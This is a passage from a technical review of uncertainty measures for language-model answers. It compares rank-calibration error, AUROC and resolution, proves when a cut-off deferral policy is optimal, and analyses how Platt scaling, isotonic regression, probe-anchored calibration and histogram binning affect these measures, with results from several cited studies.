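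Walz and colleagues then reanalysed the 2024 data from Huang and colleagues, leaving out Meadow and verbalized confidence. Three models, three datasets, five measures and four grades gave 180 configurations. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, all 120 CMA values were significantly above 1/2 at the 1% level. On SQuAD, many values for the two Llama-2 models were below 1/2. They suggest that the task may explain this, because a model answering from a supplied passage can be uncertain about the exact wording as well as the facts.

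The CMA results support some of the earlier findings. NLL with base Llama-2 on SQuAD under METEOR has both the worst RCE, 0.419, and the lowest CMA, 0.411. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, NLL and semantic entropy again fall behind the degree measure when METEOR replaces Rouge-L.

The choice of the best measure changes more between RCE and CMA. Across the 36 combinations of model, dataset and grade, NLL has the lowest RCE in 19 and semantic entropy in none, but each has the highest CMA in ten. For example, for the chat version of Llama-2 on TriviaQA under Rouge-L, NLL has the lower RCE (0.024 against 0.034), but semantic entropy has the higher CMA (0.777 against 0.750). Semantic entropy may order the bins slightly less consistently but separate good answers from bad ones more widely.

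Overall, Walz and colleagues found only a loose relation between CMA and RCE. These configurations, all graded by Rouge-L, show how far apart they can be:

| Model | Dataset | Measure | RCE | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | NLL | 0.038 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2 chat | SQuAD | NLL | 0.052 | 0.559 |
| Llama-2 chat | Natural Questions | NLL | 0.167 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2 base | SQuAD | Degree | 0.139 | 0.453 |
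| Llama-2 base | SQuAD | NLL | 0.187 | 0.426 |

NLL has almost the same low RCE for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA as for Llama-2 chat on SQuAD, but it is far more useful for GPT-3.5, because RCE doesn't measure how steeply correctness falls as uncertainty rises. For Llama-2 chat, RCE is three times as high on Natural Questions as on SQuAD, but CMA is practically the same.

The last two rows are more surprising. Their RCEs, 0.139 and 0.187, are well below the 0.35 expected from a random order, yet their CMAs are below 1/2, which means that better answers tend to have higher uncertainty. One possible reason is that a few bins with low uncertainty contain very poor answers. RCE depends only on how many places a bin is out of position, while CMA also depends on how much worse its answers are.

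Another reason is that RCE compares average grades, while CMA compares ranks. Suppose half of the answers have low uncertainty, and 40% of those are graded 1 and 60% are graded 0. The other half have high uncertainty and are all graded 0.3. The average grade is 0.4 at low uncertainty and 0.3 at high uncertainty, so the RCE is 0. But an answer with high uncertainty usually has a higher grade than one with low uncertainty, so CMA is only 0.41. RCE is more appropriate if the size of a grade means something beyond its rank, and CMA if not. This conflict can't arise when answers are graded only as right or wrong, because AUROC is then always above 1/2 if the curve falls throughout.

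### Answering only the least uncertain questions

Ordering matters most when a system answers some questions and leaves the rest to a person. The simplest policy accepts every answer whose uncertainty is below a cut-off $t$. If the correctness curve never rises with uncertainty, no other policy based on the same uncertainty score can achieve higher expected correctness among accepted answers at the same acceptance rate.

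To prove this, let $a(u)$ be the probability that a policy accepts an answer with uncertainty $u$, and let $q=\mathbb{E}[a(U)]$ be its acceptance rate. The expected correctness of the accepted answers is $\mathbb{E}[a(U)\,\text{reg}(U)]/q$. Let $a^*$ be the cut-off policy with the same rate, which accepts everything below $t$, nothing above it, and as many answers at exactly $t$ as it needs to reach $q$. Then for every $u$,

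$$\bigl(a^*(u)-a(u)\bigr)\bigl(\text{reg}(u)-\text{reg}(t)\bigr)\ge 0 .$$

Below $t$, neither factor is negative, because $a^*(u)=1$ and the curve is at least as high as at $t$. Above $t$, neither factor is positive. At $t$, the second factor is zero. Averaging over all answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a^*(U)-a(U))\,\text{reg}(U)\bigr]\ge \text{reg}(t)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[a^*(U)-a(U)\bigr]=0,$$

since both policies accept the same share. The cut-off policy is therefore at least as good. Flat stretches do no harm in this argument, although RCE counts them as errors.

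If the curve rises somewhere, the guarantee fails for at least one acceptance rate. Suppose $u<v$, both values occur with positive probability, and $\text{reg}(u)<\text{reg}(v)$. At some acceptance rate, the best policy accepts exactly the answers whose expected correctness is at least $\text{reg}(v)$, so it accepts answers with uncertainty $v$ and rejects those with uncertainty $u$. No single cut-off on uncertainty can match this policy, because any cut-off that accepts $v$ also accepts $u$.

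For the four-level measure, the failure occurs when the system accepts half of the answers.

| Share accepted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a cut-off on uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Best accuracy available | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The cut-off accepts levels 1 and 2, which have an average accuracy of 0.70. Accepting levels 1 and 3 instead would raise this to 0.80, with a third fewer errors. At 25% and 75%, the cut-off is already optimal because levels 2 and 3 are on the same side of it. How many errors a reversal adds therefore depends on where the cut-off is, which neither RCE nor AUROC takes into account.

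A correct order guarantees only the best use of the available score. The measure with averages from 0.603 to 0.597 is rank-calibrated, but accepting its more certain half gives an accuracy of 0.602, far below the 0.70 of the misordered measure. Resolution limits what any policy can gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, accepting a share $q$ of the answers can raise expected correctness above its overall average by at most

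$$\sqrt{\text{resolution}\times\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

When the system accepts half of the answers, the limit is 0.224 for the original four-level measure and 0.002 for the nearly flat one.

### Deferral with stated confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether the confidence that small models state in words can support such a policy. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each question, the models gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

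The policy needed a guarantee on its error rate. For each model and task, Shen used 200 graded questions to count the errors among answers above each possible confidence threshold. The Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard binomial bound, converts each count into an upper bound that the true error rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so Shen divided the 5% by the number of thresholds. The system could answer alone only if the bound did not exceed a fixed maximum error rate.

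Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed with a budget of 20%, and none passed with a budget of 10%. Calibration was not the main obstacle. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, reduced ECE from as much as 0.687 to between 0.015 and 0.116. But it kept the answers in the same order, so AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.66.

| Model and task | Errors if it answers everything | Share accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
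|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Stated confidence contributed little to the two successes on ARC-Challenge, because both models were already within the 20% budget on the test questions before deferring any. The confidence threshold made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where the system had to leave more than half of the questions to a person.

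There were no successes at 10% partly because the calibration sets are small. With 20 possible thresholds, a system that accepts all 200 answers can be certified at a 10% error rate only if it makes at most 8 errors, or 4%. Even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, with a true error rate of about 8%, would usually fail. A larger calibration set would help in that case, but not for models whose confidence is almost unrelated to correctness.

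### Gating with a trained confidence score

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight confidence scores on answers from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. Their own score, the confidence head, is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations after the last token. They trained it on about 75,000 graded answers. Three other trained scores used only the text of the passage, question and answer. The other four needed no training on graded answers: the average token probability, a purpose-built decision model called Laya, a separate call asking Gemma to judge the answer, and a confidence that Gemma stated along with its answer.

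They evaluated the scores on another 10,705 answers, of which 81% were correct, and measured how many answers a system could accept while keeping at least 95% of the accepted answers correct. The table includes the best of the three text-based scores at this target.

| Score | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Resolution | AUROC | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
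| Text-based score (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Separate judgement by Gemma | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |

Before rescaling, the three scores with the best ECE were the least useful for automation. Afterwards, every score had an ECE of at most 0.02, and resolution was the main remaining difference. Alves and Vermeersch explain this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 or 0):

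$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-P(\text{right}\mid C))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}}-\text{resolution}+\pi(1-\pi).$$

The last term depends only on the model's accuracy. Rescaling nearly eliminates the calibration error, so the remaining differences in Brier score come almost entirely from resolution. After rescaling, the confidence head had a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the stated confidence and 0.16 for a constant score.

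Laya is a practical example of good order with little steepness. Even before rescaling, its accuracy closely followed its confidence across the whole range, so higher confidence generally meant better answers. But its resolution was less than half that of the confidence head, and almost none of its answers met the 95% target. Alves and Vermeersch did not compute RCE, but a low value would not have shown whether Laya was useful here.

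Resolution and AUROC don't fully predict the share of accepted answers either. The random forest and the average token probability both have an AUROC of 0.80. At a target of 90%, they let the system accept 73.1% and 71.8% of the answers, not far below the confidence head's 85.5%, but at 95% they fall far behind it. The share accepted under a strict target depends on whether the answers with the very highest scores are free of errors, while AUROC and resolution average over the whole range of scores.

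Coarse scores were another problem. Gemma's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values and its separate judgements only 13, with most answers at a single value. A threshold must accept or reject all answers with the same value together, so when using the judgements, the system could accept the same 0.5% of answers at targets of 90%, 95% and 97%.

The comparison favours the trained scores, because their training data contained answers to the same kinds of question as in the evaluation. About 98% of the evaluated answers came from SQuAD, and a larger model might rate its own answers more accurately than Gemma-2-2b does. Both researchers work for the consultancy that funded the study, and they have not released their code. On six other question-answering datasets, the confidence head still had the highest AUROC on each, but the share of answers that could be automated with it at 95% accuracy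 fell to 20.7%, compared with at most 0.4% for any other score.

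## Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores

Recalibration methods that keep the order of the scores fit a map from old scores to new ones on a calibration split, a set of graded answers used only for this purpose. Platt scaling and temperature scaling normally change the scores but keep their order, so they can't improve rank-calibration. In Shen's tests of stated confidence, Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but left AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression never reverses the order either, but it can merge different scores into ties, which is enough to reduce the true RCE to 0.

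### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling passes the uncertainty $U$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$C=\sigma(b-aU),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The calibration split determines only two numbers, the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. One chooses them to minimise the log loss,

$$-\sum_i\bigl[A_i\ln C_i+(1-A_i)\ln(1-C_i)\bigr],$$

which makes Platt scaling a logistic regression with the score as its only input. The raw score may have any range, so NLL needs no conversion beforehand. The same formula also accepts grades between 0 and 1.

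Temperature scaling starts from a confidence $p$ and has a single parameter $T$, which divides the log-odds:

$$C=\sigma\!\left(\frac1T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 1/2. With $T=2$, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any $T$, so temperature scaling can't correct a score that is too high throughout its range. Beta calibration is more flexible, with three parameters in $\sigma(a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c)$.

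The four-level measure has average correctness 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. With unlimited data, Platt scaling gives $a=0.73$ and $b=2.29$, and the four confidences are 0.83, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.35. The ECE is 0.12, slightly better than the 0.15 of the confidences $1-U/5$. Any strictly decreasing curve leaves the ECE above 0.05, because it must give level 2 a higher confidence than level 3, although level 2's correctness is 0.2 lower. The errors at these two levels therefore add up to more than 0.2, which is divided by four in the average over levels.

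### Why RCE and AUROC stay the same

Let $f$ be strictly increasing and let $V=f(U)$ be the new score. Since $f$ never sends two values to the same number, knowing $V$ is as good as knowing $U$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid V=f(u)]=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U=u]=\text{reg}(u).$$

Every answer therefore keeps its expected correctness. For two answers with uncertainties $U$ and $U'$, we also have $f(U')\le f(U)$ exactly when $U'\le U$. Both probabilities in the definition of RCE are then unchanged for every answer, so the RCE is unchanged too.

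AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the lower $V$ exactly when it has the lower $U$, and the two tie in $V$ exactly when they tie in $U$, so AUROC is unchanged. A strictly decreasing $f$ turns an uncertainty measure into a confidence measure, and the same argument applies with the inequalities for $V$ reversed.

Resolution doesn't change either, nor does the accuracy of the accepted answers at any given acceptance rate. Even the binned estimate of RCE stays the same, because each bin contains the same answers and the bin averages come in the same order. However, a system with a fixed cut-off, such as one that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, may accept far more or far fewer answers after recalibration.

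### Fits that reverse or reorder the answers

The log loss doesn't force the slope $a$ to be positive. If correctness tends to rise with the raw uncertainty, the best fit has a negative slope, and the new confidence also rises with $U$. Platt scaling therefore corrects a fully inverted score. Suppose the four averages were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Before the fit, the RCE is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.240. Afterwards they are 0 and 0.760, the same as if the original score had been in the right order. But Platt scaling can only reverse the order as a whole, so it can't swap levels 2 and 3 of the original example and leave the other two in place.

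Temperature scaling can change the order of the scores if it is applied to tokens instead of finished scores. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits to probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature keeps the order of the possible tokens at one position, but it can change the order of two answers, because a token's new probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens at its position.

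For example, suppose two answers are each a single token. The first has probability 0.6, and its four alternatives have 0.1 each. The second has probability 0.5, and its only alternative also has 0.5. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability by its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first answer drops to 0.38 and the second stays at 0.5, so the first is now less certain. Answers of several tokens multiply such probabilities and can switch order in the same way. The invariance proof doesn't apply here, because the new score isn't a function of the old one.

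For function calls, Ye and colleagues left out the tokens that involve no decision. This also changes NLL before summing, and it improved calibration.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape for the curve. Among all functions $T$ that never rise with uncertainty, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration split,

$$\sum_i\bigl(A_i-T(U_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

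The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact solution:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and make each distinct value a block, with its average grade as the fitted value.
2. Go through the blocks in order of uncertainty. If a block has a higher average than the one before it, merge the two and give the merged block the average grade of all its answers.
3. Compare the merged block with the block before it, and merge again if necessary.
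4. Stop when the averages fall from each block to the next.

On the four-level measure, the first violation is at level 3, whose average of 0.7 is above level 2's 0.5. The algorithm merges the two levels at 0.6. This is below level 1's 0.9 and above level 4's 0.3, so the algorithm stops with 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is the best common value because the squared error $(0.5-x)^2+(0.7-y)^2$, subject to $x \ge y$, is smallest at $x=y=0.6$. If level 2 had three times as many answers as level 3, the merged value would be 0.55.

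Step 3 is needed when a merge creates a new violation. With averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 at three equally common levels, merging the last two gives 0.7, which is above 0.6, so all three are merged to 0.67.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel note that there are no settings to tune and that, once the answers are sorted, the running time is proportional to their number. If the original score is already a confidence, it is one of the candidate fits, so the chosen fit can't have a higher squared error than the original score on the calibration split.

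### Whether isotonic regression can improve rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues argue that monotone transformations leave RCE unchanged, so Platt scaling and isotonic regression "will not improve rank-calibration". The invariance proof supports this for strictly monotone maps. It does not hold for isotonic regression, which gives some answers with different old scores the same new score, making the new score less informative than the old one.

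In the example, the new score takes three values, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each equals the fraction of answers with that score that are right. The score is calibrated, so by Huang and colleagues' Theorem 1 it is also rank-calibrated, and the RCE falls from 0.125 to 0.

The same holds whenever the fit uses the true averages of a finite number of levels, because each block's value is the average correctness of its answers. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, prove it for any distribution of scores, continuous ones included. If $T$ is the ideal isotonic fit, then

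$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid T]=T .$$

Expected correctness equals $T$, so it rises strictly with $T$. This holds even when grades aren't binary, so the ideal isotonic fit to Rouge-L also has an RCE of 0.

The binned estimator hides most of the improvement because it penalises ties. With one bin for each original level, the empirical RCE falls only from 1/6 to 1/12, and with 20 bins it falls only from 0.184 to 0.171. Someone who checked the claim in the usual way could easily conclude that isotonic regression had done almost nothing. Keeping tied answers together gives the correct value of 0.

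Smoothing the fit can undo the improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several variants of isotonic regression, including one that replaces the steps with a continuous curve. If the curve is strictly decreasing, however slight the slope, it gives the merged answers different values again, in their original order, and the RCE returns to 0.125.

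### What merging gains and loses

The table compares the three versions of the four-level score. Accuracy on the accepted half assumes that the system breaks ties at random.

| | $1-U/5$ | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.83, 0.70, 0.53, 0.35 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 |
| RCE | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
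| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.734 |
| Resolution | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy on the accepted half | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.209 | 0.195 |

AUROC rises because each merge creates ties from pairs that were more often in the wrong order than in the right one. With ten answers per level, 50 pairs combine a right answer from one of the two middle levels with a wrong answer from the other. The right answer has lower uncertainty in 15 of these pairs and higher uncertainty in 35. Each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the merge raises the total for these pairs from 15 to 25, a gain of 10 out of 384 pairs overall. Merges by pool-adjacent-violators can therefore never lower AUROC on the data used for the fit, though they can lower it on new answers.

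When accepting half of the answers, the system takes all of level 1 and a random half of the merged level, for an accuracy of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The best policy, which accepts levels 1 and 3, would reach 0.80. No policy based on the merged score can do this, because the score is now the same for levels 2 and 3. The fall in resolution measures the same loss.

Isotonic regression can remove all of the information in a score. If the averages at four successive levels are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the first two levels merge at 0.4, the third joins them at 0.5, and the fourth brings the single remaining block to 0.6. A fully inverted score thus becomes a constant, with an RCE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and no resolution. Platt scaling with a negative slope would have kept all of the score's information. It is therefore worth fitting isotonic regression in both directions and keeping the fit with the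 smaller squared error.

### Differences the score never showed and differences lost in merging

Dey and colleagues place this loss beside another that no recalibration can repair. Let $Z$ stand for everything a predictor could use about an answer, such as the question, the text and the model's internal activations, and let $m(Z)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid Z]$ be the answer's expected correctness given all of it. For any map $\tau$ of a confidence score $C$, with correctness curve $\overline{\text{reg}}$,

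$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A-\tau(C))^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid Z)]}_{N}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(m(Z)\mid C)]}_{I}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(C)-\overline{\text{reg}}(C))^2\bigr].$$

This follows from splitting $A-\tau(C)$ into $A-m(Z)$, $m(Z)-\overline{\text{reg}}(C)$ and $\overline{\text{reg}}(C)-\tau(C)$. The first part has mean zero given $Z$ and the second has mean zero given $C$, so the cross terms in the squared sum have mean zero.

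$N$ is noise that even the best predictor faces. $I$ is the variation in expected correctness among answers with the same score, and it doesn't depend on $\tau$. Only the last term responds to recalibration. An unrestricted map could reduce it to zero by copying the correctness curve, but the best map that never reverses the order leaves a remainder $G$, the squared distance between the curve and the ideal isotonic fit. For the four-level measure,

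$$G=\tfrac14\bigl(0.1^2+0.1^2\bigr)=0.005,$$

which is exactly the drop in resolution.

Dey and colleagues illustrate $I$ with a model that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. 80% of the answers are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE, the RCE and $G$ are all 0, but $I$ is 0.16 because anyone who looked at the questions could predict every error. The repeated wrong answers that dragged down level 2 in an earlier example also contribute to $I$.

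In another of their examples, $I$ is 0 but $G$ is not. Three equally common confidences of 0, 0.5 and 1 go with answers graded 0, 1 and 0.5, respectively. Each confidence corresponds to exactly one grade, so a map free to reorder the scores could predict every grade perfectly. Isotonic regression can't reorder them and assigns 0.75 to the last two, so $G$ is 1/24, or about 0.042.

After the ideal isotonic fit, answers with the same new score still differ in expected correctness, with an average variance of $I+G$. Checking the score's calibration cannot reveal these differences.

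### Isotonic fits on finite samples

A real calibration split gives only estimates of the averages. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel point out that an isotonic fit is exactly calibrated only on the answers used to fit it, and that no method can guarantee exact calibration on new answers from finite data. Similarly, a measure that is rank-calibrated on the calibration split may not be rank-calibrated on new answers.

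With ten graded answers at each of the four levels, level 2 has a higher average than level 3 in about 12% of calibration splits. The two levels then look correctly ordered, so the algorithm does not merge them, and the RCE on new answers usually stays at 0.125. With 100 answers per level, this happens in only about 0.1% of splits. The algorithm also often merges neighbouring levels that are in the right order when their averages are close, but merging them then loses little resolution.

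The ends of the scale cause more trouble. Suppose the score is continuous and 90% of the most certain answers are right. If the single most certain answer in the calibration split is right, its block has an average of 1, and no later block can have a higher average that would force a merge. The fitted map then gives a confidence of exactly 1 to every new answer that is at least as certain. This happens in 90% of splits, although the true accuracy is 0.9. Similarly, if the least certain answer is wrong, the map gives a confidence of exactly 0 at that end. Some of the variants that Gharoun and colleagues list address this problem, for example by averaging over many plausible monotone curves or by merging small bins until their averages are statistically reliable.

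Another approach, Venn-Abers prediction, reports an interval. It refits the isotonic regression twice for each new answer, once assuming the answer is right and once assuming it is wrong. With ten answers per level, a new answer at level 4 would get 4/11 and 3/11, or 0.36 and 0.27. One of the two numbers is guaranteed to come from a calibrated prediction, and the difference between them shows how much a single grade can change the result. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend the method from right-or-wrong labels to continuous outcomes.

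According to Dey and colleagues, isotonic regression's squared error beyond that of the best monotone map shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ for $n$ calibration questions, so eight times as many questions cut this excess to about a quarter. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is steadier in small samples, but if the correctness curve isn't S-shaped, more data won't remove the resulting error.

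### Fitting the map without grades for the new questions

A map fitted to one kind of question may not suit another, and grades for the new kind may be unavailable. Dey and colleagues propose Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC) for this case. It first uses graded questions of the old kind (the source) to train a probe, a separate model that predicts correctness from the language model's internal state and token probabilities. The probe then scores answers to ungraded questions of the new kind (the target), and isotonic regression fits the original confidence scores to these predictions instead of to grades. Once the map is fitted, the system needs only the original confidence score.

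The probe's errors matter only if they don't cancel out among answers with the same score. Dey and colleagues checked this with three artificial probes that had the same mean squared error. For two of the probes, the errors cancelled out at each score level, and after calibration on 2,000 questions their maps had a squared error within 0.00004 of the lowest possible. The third probe was 0.08 too high everywhere, and its map had a squared error 0.0064 above the lowest possible, a gap that more data could not reduce.

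They then tested PAIC on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, sampling eight answers to each question. The original confidence was the exponential of the negative length-normalised NLL. Each fit used 500 graded source questions and, for PAIC, 500 ungraded target questions. The target questions were harder mathematics problems, problems from a different mathematics dataset, or science questions when the source questions covered history and general knowledge. The table gives the mean squared error on target questions for five of the six combinations of model and shift.

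| Shift | Model | Unchanged score | Platt, source grades | Isotonic, source grades | PAIC | Isotonic, target grades | Probe used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Qwen | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.139 |
| New dataset | Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| New dataset | Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| New subject | Llama | 0.325 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
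| New subject | Qwen | 0.253 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.074 |

Across all six combinations, PAIC's error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of isotonic regression fitted to source grades. For Qwen on the new dataset, recalibrating with source grades was worse than not recalibrating.

Little of the benefit seems to come from merging scores. A beta curve fitted to the same probe predictions with the same squared loss came within 0.0014 of PAIC on average in every combination, even though such a curve normally keeps all scores distinct. A flexible map that could reorder the scores, fitted to source grades, was slightly worse than isotonic regression in three of the five rows and at most about 0.003 better in the other two. This suggests that $G$ was small for this score, although a test on shifted questions doesn't measure $G$ cleanly.

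The probe always had the lowest error. In four of the five rows, switching from isotonic regression with target grades to the probe reduced the error more than switching from source grades to target grades had. Dey and colleagues caution that a better fitted predictor doesn't prove that $I$ is large, but the pattern is consistent with a score that omits much of the information in the model's internal state. They found the same pattern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. For all four models, using a probe directly gave a squared error 0.012 to 0.017 lower than first reducing its predictions to a monotone function of the original confidence.

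These are small models, and the experiments reused answers from earlier analyses. PAIC also had no clear advantage when the shift was only in presentation, such as renamed entities or reordered facts.

Because recalibration can do harm, Dey and colleagues add a test for deciding whether to adopt a new map. It compares the squared errors of the old and new scores on separately graded questions and treats each question as a bet that the new score is better. For a fixed stake $s$ between 0 and 1, the winnings after $n$ questions are

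$$E=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right),$$

where $D_j$ is the new score's squared error on question $j$ minus the old score's, and $B$ is the largest size this difference can have. If the new score is no better, each factor averages at most 1, so the winnings do too, and they reach 20 with a probability of at most 5%. (The full method averages over several stakes and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of candidates.) In 47,400 replayed comparisons, this rule adopted an improvement in 43%, against 15% for a more conventional bound. Most of the adopted candidates used the probe's inputs directly instead of remapping the original score.

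A lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions. In one test on harder mathematics problems, the system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent the rest for review. With Qwen, refitting the map lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. On a score that an earlier supervised method had already calibrated, thresholds chosen on the original values gave a lower average decision loss than thresholds on the remapped values in 23 of 24 settings.

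## Recalibration by histogram binning

Histogram binning can change the order of the scores, so it can swap two levels that are in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and it lowered the empirical RCE in all 24 configurations they tried. But the new order comes entirely from averages of the graded answers, so it is only as reliable as those averages.

### The algorithm

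1. Split the graded answers at random into a calibration half and a test half.
2. Choose cut points that divide the uncertainty scores into $B$ bins with equal numbers of answers.
3. In each bin, average the correctness scores of the calibration answers.
4. Give each new answer the average of the bin that its uncertainty falls into.

The result is a step-function estimate of the correctness curve, which is used as a score. Only step 3 uses the grades, and the averages do not have to decrease from one bin to the next.

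The new score is a confidence, because a higher value means a better answer, but Huang and colleagues write it as an uncertainty, $U_{\text{cal}}$. Using it as an uncertainty measure requires reversing it, for example by subtracting it from 1. Otherwise, even a perfect result would look fully inverted, with an empirical RCE of about 0.53 for 20 bins. The published values are far lower, so Huang and colleagues must have reversed the score in their evaluation.

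Their description also takes the cut points from the test half. This reveals no grades, because cut points depend only on the uncertainty scores, but such a system couldn't score a new answer until it had collected a whole batch. This may be a notation error. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) takes the cut points from the calibration data, as a deployed system would need to.

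Tied scores can also cause problems here. Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers a score of 100% and its other scores are in the right order, so that the RCE is 0. Twenty equal-sized bins would split the answers scored 100% into 12 groups that differ only by chance. Their averages would differ slightly, and the RCE would rise to 0.165. Keeping tied answers in one bin avoids this but makes the bins unequal.

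### Swapping levels and merging them

The four-level measure has average correctness 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 at levels 1 to 4. With unlimited data and one bin per level, binning sets each level's confidence to its average correctness, so level 3 now correctly ranks above level 2. With two bins, levels 1 and 2 share a confidence of 0.7, and levels 3 and 4 share 0.5.

| | Original, as $1-U/5$ | Isotonic regression | Four bins | Two bins |
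|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 |
| RCE | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.734 | 0.760 | 0.604 |
| Accuracy on the accepted half | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.230 |

Four bins give the best possible result on every row. The AUROC of 0.760 is the highest any score based on these four levels can reach. The accepted half now consists of levels 1 and 3, whereas isotonic regression could only merge the two middle levels.

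Two bins also bring the RCE to 0, but they make the score worse. The AUROC falls below the original 0.708, and the Brier score rises even though the original confidences were badly calibrated and the new ones are perfectly calibrated.

With unlimited data, histogram binning is guaranteed to give an RCE of 0, however the bins are formed. If $V$ is the true average correctness of an answer's bin, then $\mathbb{E}[A\mid V]=V$, as for the ideal isotonic fit. For example, if answers were assigned to bins by coin toss, all the bins would have the same average, so the new score would be constant and its RCE would be 0.

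The loss shows up in the resolution, which splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{reg}(U))=\operatorname{Var}(V)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\text{reg}(U)\mid \text{bin})\bigr].$$

The original score's resolution is the sum of the binned score's resolution and the variation inside the bins, which binning discards. With two bins, the original 0.050 splits into 0.010 and 0.040, so binning removes four fifths of the resolution. A low RCE after binning therefore means little unless the resolution is reported with it.

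### The 2024 results

Huang and colleagues tested the method on one measure, semantic entropy, with answers from GPT-3.5. These are some of the results at temperature 1.0:

| Dataset | Grade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | METEOR | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | Rouge-L | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Natural Questions | Rouge-L | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| SQuAD | Rouge-L | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| SQuAD | Embedding similarity | 0.113 | 0.050 |
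| Meadow | Rouge-L | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| Meadow | Embedding similarity | 0.177 | 0.083 |

In all 24 configurations, the error fell by 42% to 80%. In the first row, the average bin was about four places out of position before binning and less than one place out afterwards.

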